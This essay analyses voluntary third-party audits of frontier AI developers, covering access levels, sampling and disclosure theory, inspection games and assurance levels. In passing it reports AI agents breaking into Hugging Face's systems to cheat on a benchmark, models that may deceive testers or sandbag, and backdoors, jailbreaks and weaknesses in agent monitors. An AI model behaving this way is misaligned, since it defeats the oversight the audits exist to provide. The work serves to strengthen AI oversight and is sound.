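# Voluntary Third-Party Audit Access to AI Developers: Its Scope and the Assurance It Gives

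## What voluntary audit access is and what it can cover

Voluntary audit access means that a company building advanced AI models lets outsiders examine them, sometimes with access to its records and staff, although no law requires it to. The outsiders may be government institutes, nonprofits or private firms. They negotiate the terms with the company, so the terms vary widely.

Outside testers often get just ten to fourteen days' notice to test a model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the company's Astra model but got only four. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave much broader access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. Six METR employees have company hardware,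 office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. People who work inside a developer on these terms are called embedded evaluators. Both nonprofits can say they assessed a leading developer, but the two assessments should give a reader very different amounts of assurance.

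### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, uses "developer" for a company that trains a leading model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. The term excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. Ideally, a third party is a person or body outside the developer with no stake in a favourable result. In practice, many evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, and the field is small enough that some are friends with developers' staff.

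An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help plan a cyberattack or whether it lies to a user when a lie would finish the task. An audit is broader. An outsider checks a developer's claims or practices against evidence and a stated standard. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when they overstep their instructions. An evaluator can give an agent a task that invites overstepping and see whether the software raises an alarm. An auditor would also want to know whether the same software runs on the company's own servers, how many alarms it raised last month, and what anyone did about them, which no test of the model can show.

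Audits are meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system or an organisation is true, for someone who cannot check it directly. Assurance comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. It also depends on who receives it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses audits by a function that belongs to the company and reports to its board. A good internal audit may give the board plenty of assurance, but it gives the public less, because the public has little more reason to trust the audit department than to trust the company.

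### Why outsiders need access at all

Anyone can sign up for a released model and test it, and that is enough to answer some questions. For example, a researcher may need only an application's inputs and outputs to find out whether it discriminates unlawfully, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

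Other events never show up in a public product. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Nobody could have learned why the agents did this by using the public version of ChatGPT. To investigate an incident like this, outsiders need to read the agents' transcripts, learn how the agents were trained and talk to the employees who ran them, all of which require access inside the company.

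Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may keep dangerous systems for internal use, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers. They already withhold some details that would help criminals get round their safeguards. As systems come to consist of several interacting models, the final answer reveals less about how the system produced it. A capable enough model may also deceive its testers or underperform on purpose, which would make its visible behaviour poor evidence when people need evidence most.

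In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that some records would be useful to malicious actors if published, and that others, such as information on computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. It would rather show them to a few evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. That seems a reasonable answer to demands for total openness, but the public still has to rely on the evaluators, and on the company having shown them the right records.

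### How one arrangement differs from another

Access arrangements vary along eight dimensions: the object of the audit, the depth of access to the model, access to records, staff interviews, duration and timing, the choice and payment of the auditor, publication rights, and the right to withdraw. A developer can be open on some of these and restrictive on others. For example, METR's team at Anthropic has a desk and can use internal tools, but it cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

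The object of an audit is whatever the auditor examines. Gomez and colleagues distinguish the model itself, the technical systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and governance, including who can approve or stop a release. The object can also be very narrow. In October 2026, SecureBio was reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report by Anthropic. An audit of a narrow object is more prone to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, where a correct finding about one part is mistaken for a finding about the whole. For example, the controls on a flagship product may work well while an internal research model has broader permissions and weaker controls. Or a company may protect its public interface carefully but leave its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, comparatively unprotected. A thief who copies the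 weights can run the model without the interface's safeguards.

Access varies in depth. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. Deeper access may add reasoning traces (the text a model generates while working toward an answer) or permission to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further, which lets the auditor see, for example, what it will do once it no longer refuses dangerous requests. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect or modify the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes an input.

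Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has since negotiated more access at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will get results of training runs with the available reasoning traces and can query intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. The right depth of access depends on what the auditor wants to find out. One organisation argued in a comment to NTIA that an auditor who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model needs the access the thief would have.

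Audit access can cover a company's records as well as its models. OpenAI's assessors can receive source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack, where employees message one another. Her objection has some force, because engineers may mention problems in chat, such as a monitor outage, that nobody writes up in technical documentation. OpenAI calls its arrangement "deep access", a phrase with no settled meaning in the field. The term is best reserved for access to non-public models together with internal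 records, data or staff.

Interviews can fill gaps that documents leave if the auditor can reach the right people. Anthropic's employees are allowed to talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). At OpenAI, Apollo deals with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. One concern is that an employee who knows of a problem may not be on the approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on it, but this helps only if they know whom to ask for.

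Time limits an audit in two ways. First, the auditor may not have enough of it. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). SecureBio narrowed the scope of its Astra assessment, and its disclosure cites a standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. Anything relevant to the audit's question that the auditor lacked permission or time to examine is a scope limit, and a careful report will list it. Second, findings go out of date. Apollo spent four months at OpenAI, far longer than SecureBio's four days, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so even Apollo's stay covered little more than one release interval. They expect findings about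 a model to age fastest and findings about governance slowest.

Developers currently choose their own auditors, but who pays varies. Anthropic will directly fund evaluation work by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). It has also disclosed that such benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Refusing a fee therefore solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator of unreleased models still needs the developer's permission to continue its work the next year, even if a foundation funds it.

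Publication rights determine how much of an audit's results outsiders can see. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two do not, but Anthropic can redact material from their published reports if it falls into narrow categories defined beforehand. The evaluators may say publicly that they think a redaction is unjustified. Some contracts are stricter. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Apollo's terms with OpenAI fall somewhere in between. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them, so readers may have little means of judging whether the conclusions follow.

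The last issue is the right to withdraw, which lets a participant leave an assessment silently if nobody has to tell the public. A developer might end an assessment that goes badly, or an auditor might walk out over missing documents. If nobody announced the assessment at the start, the public won't notice that the report never came. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, sometimes leave outside evaluators unnamed, and that contract terms rarely become public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* at least names the four organisations involved, so outsiders can count the reports when they arrive.

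### What "voluntary" means

Access is voluntary when no law compels it and the developer may refuse, limit or end it. Contracts usually govern this access and can tightly restrict the evaluator. For example, METR's embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A developer may also be under public pressure when it grants voluntary access. OpenAI announced its four assessors after months of bad news about its agents.

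Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The idea dates back at least to the comments NTIA collected for its 2024 report, one of which suggested the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as a model. Unlike a developer that grants access voluntarily, a bank cannot choose its examiner or remove them.

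Some laws compel access to AI developers, but most of that access is new or has yet to take effect. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't oblige a developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, but only from 2028. California's 2026 law concerns a registry of auditors, which by itself doesn't require developers to give auditors access. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law mandates third-party evaluation, which is still roughly correct if it means audits that developers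 must undergo today.

Voluntary audit access grew out of a series of promises. In July 2023, leading developers told the White House that they would let outside experts test their systems before release. At the Bletchley summit that November, governments and companies backed state testing of new models, and Britain launched an institute to do it. Around the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed further safety commitments that mentioned outside evaluation "as appropriate". By September 2025, OpenAI had agreements with the American and British institutes, which its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as an employee, and six companies signed a White House accord that includes working with an external auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in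 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's agreements of that November fall short of its chief executive's pledge, though he is glad to have them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

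## Theory: what an auditor can conclude from what the developer chooses to show

A developer that negotiates the terms of its own audit has some say over what the auditor sees. Suppose a developer has completed 20 training runs. Outsiders think there is a 30% chance that 4 of those runs had a serious safeguard failure, such as a monitor that stopped working while an AI agent was active, and a 70% chance that none did. An auditor has time to examine 5 runs. She would recognise any failure in the runs she examines, and she finds none. How worried should outsiders still be?

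### Who picks the runs

It depends mostly on how she came to look at those 5. Suppose she drew them at random. If the 4 failures exist, she misses them all only when her 5 runs all come from the 16 good ones. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to pick k things from n:

Chance of missing every failure = C(16,5) / C(20,5) = 4,368 / 15,504 = 28%

So she has a 72% chance of catching at least one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that the failures exist even though she found nothing:

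Probability after a clean result = (0.30 × miss) / (0.30 × miss + 0.70)

Here "miss" is the chance of missing every failure. With a miss chance of 0.28, a clean result cuts the probability from 30% to about 11%, which is a decent reduction for 5 runs. If she had time for 10, she would have a 96% chance of catching a failure, and a clean result would cut the probability to about 2%.

Now suppose the developer first exempts 4 runs, perhaps because they are commercially sensitive, and 3 of those 4 are failures. The auditor draws 5 of the remaining 16, which contain only one failure, so she has a 5/16 (31%) chance of catching it and a 69% chance of missing it. With that chance of a miss, the formula gives about 23%. A nuclear-weapon state has a similar power to exclude when it lists which of its facilities are open to international inspectors.

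In both cases, she could report that she examined five runs at random and found no failures. A reader who doesn't know about the exemption will arrive at 11% when the right figure is 23%. The same mistake happens if the developer just tells the auditor that it had 16 runs, so she needs a complete list of runs as much as a fair sample from it.

Finally, suppose the developer knows which runs failed and picks the 5 itself. Even if some failed, it can pick 5 of the 16 clean runs, so the auditor will see a clean sample either way. The miss chance is 1, and the formula gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70), which is the 30% that outsiders started with. She has learned only that at least 5 of the 20 runs were clean, which everyone already accepted.

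It is optimistic to assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If she recognised only half of the failures she looked at, a random draw would catch one 43% of the time rather than 72%, and a clean result would still leave a 20% chance that the runs contain failures. Deep access is valuable partly because an auditor who can only query a model may see a failure without recognising it. But deep access doesn't correct a biased sample, because an auditor who can read everything about 5 runs that the developer picked still knows nothing about the other 15.

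An evaluator can sometimes learn more from selected results than from random ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees random results with one who sees only the highest results from a larger batch. For example, an exam candidate might answer her favourite question out of ten. An examiner who knows she had ten to choose from will discount a good answer, but he may still learn more from it than from her answer to a random question. Whether he does depends on how luck affects the results. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the best result in a big batch is a fairly steady guide to ability, so selection helps the examiner. If the noise is exponential, unusually high scores are more common, and he learns less from a selected answer than from a random one.

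These findings don't help the auditor in the example, because each run has only two possible results and the developer has more clean runs than it needs to show. They would help her if she saw a graded measure, such as the share of planted attacks that a monitor caught in each run, and knew that she was seeing the best 5 of 20. But with the same normal noise, Di Tillio and colleagues find that an evaluator who sees only results above a fixed bar does worse than one who sees random data. A developer that shares only the runs that passed its internal review is selecting in roughly this way.

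Being able to choose the sample can also hurt the developer. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who knows of several workable policies and puts one to a responder, who can approve or reject it but often can't judge it. In the main example, every policy benefits the proposer, and a randomly chosen policy also benefits the responder on average. But the responder knows the proposer will be tempted to pick the policy that suits him best. If she can never judge the proposal, she should trust him when he has at most three policies to choose from, but not when he has four or more.

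With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can judge the proposal, the proposer offers a policy that benefits both of them about 84% of the time, yet she accepts only 34% of his proposals. If he chose the policy at random instead, his expected payoff would rise by around 55% and hers about tenfold. Ali and colleagues also find that both sides can gain when the responder can judge proposals more often, because she then accepts more of them.

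The model is about approving policies, but its lesson seems to carry over to auditing companies. If a developer has 20 clean runs and picks 5 to show, a sensible reader's doubt stays at 30%. If the auditor draws the 5 instead, that doubt falls to 11%, with no more runs examined. An honest developer therefore has a selfish reason to let the auditor choose.

Instead of leaving the choice to chance, the developer could share it with the auditor. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) studies procedures in which two parties with opposed interests share the choice, as lawyers do when each side strikes jurors. In one of these, the Quantile mechanism, one party first divides up the population. This procedure yields a more representative sample than random selection does, but it relies on what the parties know about the population and assumes they know each other's preferences. An auditor who has never seen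 the 20 runs has little of this knowledge, so a random draw is probably better for her.

### When the auditor comes, and who knows in advance

Completed training runs usually leave records. Other failures leave few traces, and then the auditor has to be there at the time. Suppose a failure lasts d days and an audit of w days starts at a random point in the year. The two overlap if the audit starts at any time from w days before the failure begins until the failure ends d days later. That is a window of w + d days, so, ignoring the ends of the year:

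Chance of overlap = (w + d) / 365

If a 14-day failure could happen at any time of the year, a 22-day audit has a 36/365, or about 10%, chance of overlapping with it. A clean result would lower outsiders' estimate of the probability of such a failure only from 30% to 28%, even if the auditors did excellent work.

Two simple changes can raise this chance. If the company keeps complete logs for 90 days and lets the auditors read them, the window grows to 126 days and the chance rises to 35%. Splitting the same 22 days into eleven two-day visits spread over the year raises the chance that a visit overlaps with the failure to 48%, though this helps only if two days is long enough to spot it.

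All of this assumes that the developer doesn't know when the auditors will come. If it knows the dates, it can fix a problem just before they arrive or put off a risky run until they have left. A developer that did this every time would reduce the chance of detection from 10% to zero, even if the auditors spent just as long on site. Advance notice doesn't change the chance of detecting failures that the developer doesn't know about, because it can't time them around the visit. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) makes the same distinction between inspection against an adversary and quality control.

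*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports field evidence that people exploit predictable inspections. In an experiment on enforcement against sales of hake, a fish, inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and some more often than others. Mystery shoppers checked what vendors were doing. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other combination, because frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the timetable. Selling fish differs from developing AI, but a developer that negotiates the audit dates in its contract already knows the timetable. The gain from eleven short visits could therefore vanish if they fell on the first Monday of every month.

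*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ad hoc assessments, which take place at the developer's discretion, from periodic assessments, assessments that follow an event such as an incident, and unannounced assessments, whose timing the evaluator decides. It recommends that evaluators stay continuously and publish at least quarterly. A continuous presence would remove most of the timing problem, because the assessment would cover the whole year, but the selection problem would remain, because evaluators would still see only the systems they have access to.

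### What silence reveals

Outsiders can sometimes learn from what a developer declines to show. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. In a simple example, developers' true safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer can prove its score for free. If the public assumes that silent developers are average, it gives them a 50, so every developer above 50 prefers to publish. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish as well. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and the public can assume that a silent developer has the lowest possible score.

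This argument holds only if disclosure costs the developer nothing and everyone knows that the developer has something to disclose. If AI audits met both conditions, a refusal would be as damning as a bad report, and nobody would need to compel disclosure.

Suppose that publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would. A developer with a score of 15 would net 5 by publishing but gets 10 by staying silent, because in this example everyone below 20 stays silent and the public gives them their average score. If the harm is equivalent to 25 points, half of all developers stay silent. Audits do have real drawbacks, and Charnock and colleagues mention exposure of intellectual property, legal and reputational risk, and staff time. A developer that refuses an audit can point to any of these, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is worried about its trade secrets or its safeguards.

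Dye (1985) models the other gap in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the business. If investors can't be sure that a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. On the scale above, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a developer has never measured its safety. Then every developer that has measured it and scored below 33 will stay silent and benefit, because the public will rate silent developers at 33. The start of an audit should therefore be public, because once outsiders know that an audit took place, the developer can no longer pass for one that has no results.

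The same reasoning applies to a developer that walks out of an assessment. Return to the 30% prior, and suppose that 50% of developers with a serious problem leave before the end, while 10% of the others leave for innocent reasons such as a dispute over staff time. If the public sees a developer leave:

Probability of a problem = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 68%

A visible exit more than doubles the probability from 30%, while a decision to stay lowers it to 19%. If the contract lets developers leave silently, as METR agreed in one of its 2026 assessments, and nobody announced who was taking part, the public sees neither event and its estimate stays at 30%. Such a clause has some merit if no developer would join without it, but it prevents outsiders from learning anything from who is missing.

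Silent exits can also make the published reports less convincing. Suppose the developer with 20 runs can hire three auditors in turn, each of whom draws 5 runs at random, and can withhold any report it dislikes. If the 4 failures exist, each auditor has a 28% chance of missing all of them, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of the three does. A reader who sees one clean report and knows how the developer got it should put the probability that the failures exist at 21%. A reader who thinks there was only one audit would put it at 11%.

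Developers had promised little protection against this by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Anthropic scored highest for transparency about evaluation results in general, but all 12 companies, including Anthropic, scored zero on whether they commit to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic's later publication terms improve on that.

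### Why unpredictable inspections deter

The analysis so far has treated failures as fixed, but a developer that expects an audit may behave better in the first place, and this is arguably the main point of having one. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. They differ from ordinary statistical problems because the inspectee can manipulate the data. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these models to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in accounting and environmental monitoring.

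The basic condition for deterrence is simple. Let G be what the inspectee gains from an undetected violation, L what it loses if the inspector catches it, and p the probability of detection. A violation is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. This is negative, so that compliance pays better, whenever:

p > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. Under this condition, a random draw with a 72% chance of detection, as in the audits above, deters any violation whose gain is less than about 2.5 times the loss. With the exemption and a 31% chance, the gain has to be less than 45% of the loss. For a surprise visit with a 10% chance, it has to be less than a ninth of the loss. If the developer picks the runs, the chance of detection is zero, so no penalty can deter a violation.

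In a voluntary audit, the developer may also influence L. It rarely faces a fine, so it mainly loses customers' trust or its reputation with government, and only if people hear about the finding. Letting the developer redact broadly or leave the audit without announcing it therefore weakens deterrence, even if the auditor is certain to find the problem.

Inspections should be random, not merely frequent, and Avenhaus illustrates why with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay, but the checks would cost more than they brought in. If they checked nobody, nobody would pay. Any fixed pattern in between would let passengers dodge the fare when they knew they were safe. Inspectors should therefore check at random, often enough that a passenger expects to lose as much in fines as he saves in fares. The share of passengers checked should equal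 the fare divided by the fine, so a €3 fare and a €60 fine would call for checking one passenger in twenty. Munich's actual figures were close to this rule, but the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, which had the same effect as advance notice.

The inspector's incentives matter too. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a basic model in which each side's equilibrium behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs. A higher penalty leads inspectors to check less often, while the rate of violation depends on the inspector's cost of checking divided by the reward for finding a violation. Evaluators who rely on a developer's goodwill for next year's access may have a smaller reward for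 finding fault, in which case the model would predict more violations. I wouldn't rely heavily on this prediction, because the model assumes perfectly rational players who randomise deliberately, but the direction seems plausible.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out how an inspector should spread a few visits over a long period. Suppose she has one visit in twelve months, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from getting away with it. The formula then gives the visit a 1 in 13 chance of falling in each of the first eleven months and a 2 in 13 chance of falling in the last. If the inspector can commit to this random schedule beforehand, an arrangement that Avenhaus and his co-authors call inspector leadership, the inspectee complies for as long as a visit is still to come. But he can count the visits and violate without risk after the last one, so he complies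 until then partly because he can wait.

A weakness of one-off assessments is that the AI developer knows when the evaluators have left. The possibility that they could return at any time should deter violations more than one long visit would, even if they rarely return. They would also have to return soon enough to catch a violation before it defeats the purpose of the agreement. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements with a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected before the agreement has failed in its purpose. For a model with a safeguard failure, the critical time might run until its public release.

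### When the auditor sees something different from what users see

Even a random draw tells an auditor less if the developer can alter the records. If the developer could disguise 2 of the 4 failed runs as successes, an auditor who drew 5 runs at random would have a 45% chance of finding at least one of the other two. A clean result would then leave a 19% probability that the failures exist, rather than 11%.

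Most formal work on this problem concerns discrimination by automated decision systems. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses the term to mean promoting a false impression that a model respects some ethical value. The paper shows that explanations of an unfair model can match its decisions closely and yet look considerably fairer than the model is.

Later work looks at platforms that give auditors a dedicated interface, which may not behave like the one users get. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) conclude that an auditor who relies on that interface alone cannot detect manipulation beyond a certain rate. She can do better with a second source of data that the platform doesn't control, even if the two sources don't match exactly, as long as she knows roughly how they should relate.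 *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an auditor who already has a dataset with known correct answers, and calculates how much unfairness a platform can still conceal from her.

These results are about simple classifiers. I doubt that the exact limits carry over to AI agents, but the general point probably does. An auditor could discover that a training run is missing from the developer's list by comparing the list with the developer's bills for computing power, or by asking engineers what they remember of a particular week, even if neither source is perfect.

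### What a chosen sample is still good for

Defenders of voluntary audits can answer much of this by pointing out that a developer can hide only the failures it knows about. If the developer in the example doesn't know which runs failed and picks 5 for reasons unrelated to safety, its choice is as good as a random draw, and the auditor again has a 72% chance of catching a failure. If it knows about 2 of the 4 failures and exempts only those, her chance falls to 49%, and a clean result leaves an 18% chance of a problem. In practice, the runs that are easiest to share may also be the well-documented and well-run ones, so even an innocent choice could be somewhat biased, though still far better than nothing.

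In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that, as Charnock and colleagues report, nobody had known about. These vulnerabilities are real even though the scope was narrow and Anthropic had agreed to it. Only a clean result loses its value when the developer chooses the sample. A voluntary audit can therefore be a good way to find bugs even if it does little to reassure the public.

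The reply is weaker on deterrence. Engineers who know that an outsider may read their monitoring logs will probably take more care over them. But this applies only to systems the auditor might see, and a developer that wanted to cut corners could do so elsewhere. Avenhaus notes that in arms control models violations concentrate where they benefit the violator most, and that inspectors should put more effort there. An auditor can't follow that advice if the developer has exempted those areas.

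An auditor can also learn how the company works from a sample the developer chose, which should make her next audit better. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who already know a developer's systems to investigate incidents faster. An auditor who has studied five clean runs knows what records a run normally produces, so she is more likely to notice when some are missing. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that a developer give evaluators its reasons whenever it denies a request for information. If the auditor could publish her refused requests and the reasons, readers would at least know that the developer had withheld four runs, and could judge whether to believe the 11% or something closer to 23%.

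## Proposals: levels of access and the assurance each supports

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the most advanced AI models relied almost entirely on black-box access, as far as the public knew. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors needed much more, and the debate about levels of access largely starts with that paper. Two proposals from January 2026, both co-written by Stephen Casper, build on it. One grades the access an evaluator gets to a model, and the other grades how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify.

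### What black-box audits miss

An auditor with black-box access can try only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter. According to Casper and colleagues, this is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) or backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave). The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. And a developer that knows her tests could change how the model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

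White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more methodically. She can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would push the model towards a particular output, such as a harmful answer, and follow them instead of guessing. Researchers have used this method to develop attacks on an openly available model, and some of these turned out to be among the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. The auditor can also alter the model's activations and see whether it misbehaves. If it doesn't, she has more reason to trust it, though she may also find failures that no real prompt would cause. By fine-tuning the model, she can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of a language model's safety training, so the training often seems to hide abilities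 rather than remove them.

No finite number of queries can prove that a failure doesn't exist. Casper and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help auditors rule failures out. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the model does or doesn't pander, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's activations reveal the user's politics. If they don't, the model can hardly be tailoring its answers to those politics. But an auditor who finds nothing may just have a poor detector, and thorough analysis of large models was still an unsolved problem in 2024. White-box access was therefore better established as a way to find problems than as a way to show that there are none.

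Even full access to a model doesn't show how the company made or uses it. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. Good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months to find, so an auditor who has the developer's settings can start testing sooner. If she learns that the people who supplied the training data came from an unrepresentative group, she can test for biases the model may have picked up from them. Documents can also show what a developer did when its own tests went badly, which she couldn't learn from the model.

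The paper surveys techniques but doesn't measure how much they help auditors, which later experiments address. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which has an interest in getting deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also treats black-box results as guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, which seems too strong, since auditors and customers may not get the same version.

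Casper and colleagues also feared that regulators would adopt black-box audits simply because they were already the norm. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. A weak audit could do harm by persuading people to trust a system that nobody had examined properly. Casper and colleagues did not demand full access for every audit, but they wanted auditors to disclose what access they had so that readers could interpret the results.

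### Grading access to a model

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make it concrete in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three Access Levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time.

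AL1 gives evaluators generous black-box access before release. They can query checkpoints, which are copies of the model from various points in its training, and a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also read the model's reasoning traces and switch its filters on and off. They learn which topics the developer excluded from the training data and which safeguards it uses, but they have only the developer's assertions about the results of its own tests. The paper describes the time at this level as minimal, but its detailed specification sets a minimum of 20 business days.

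AL2 adds grey-box access, or limited access to the model's internals. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces. Seeing the probabilities can save a great deal of testing. For example, if a model has to answer yes or no to a dangerous request and says yes once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing a yes. An evaluator who can see the probabilities may be able to read off the 0.01% after a single query, though this works less well if the model reasons at length before it answers.

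AL3 gives auditors full white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete reports and transcripts of the developer's own tests, and more than 20 business days for the audit.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. A backdoor may be very hard to find by querying, even with the full training data, and an evaluator with only a few days won't get through much documentation. In 2025, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues found no public evidence that any outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. They still considered AL2 clearly achievable, because they thought it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expected existing technical and legal safeguards to handle any that remained.

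They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the results. But someone, usually the developer, has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluation begins. A developer that underestimates its model would choose shallow access, making evaluators less likely to discover the mistake.

### Grading confidence in a company

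An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and still know nothing about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe what an audit of the company can establish and what the auditor must take on trust. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the later dates assume significant investment.

| Level | Duration | Cost | Feasible |
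|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

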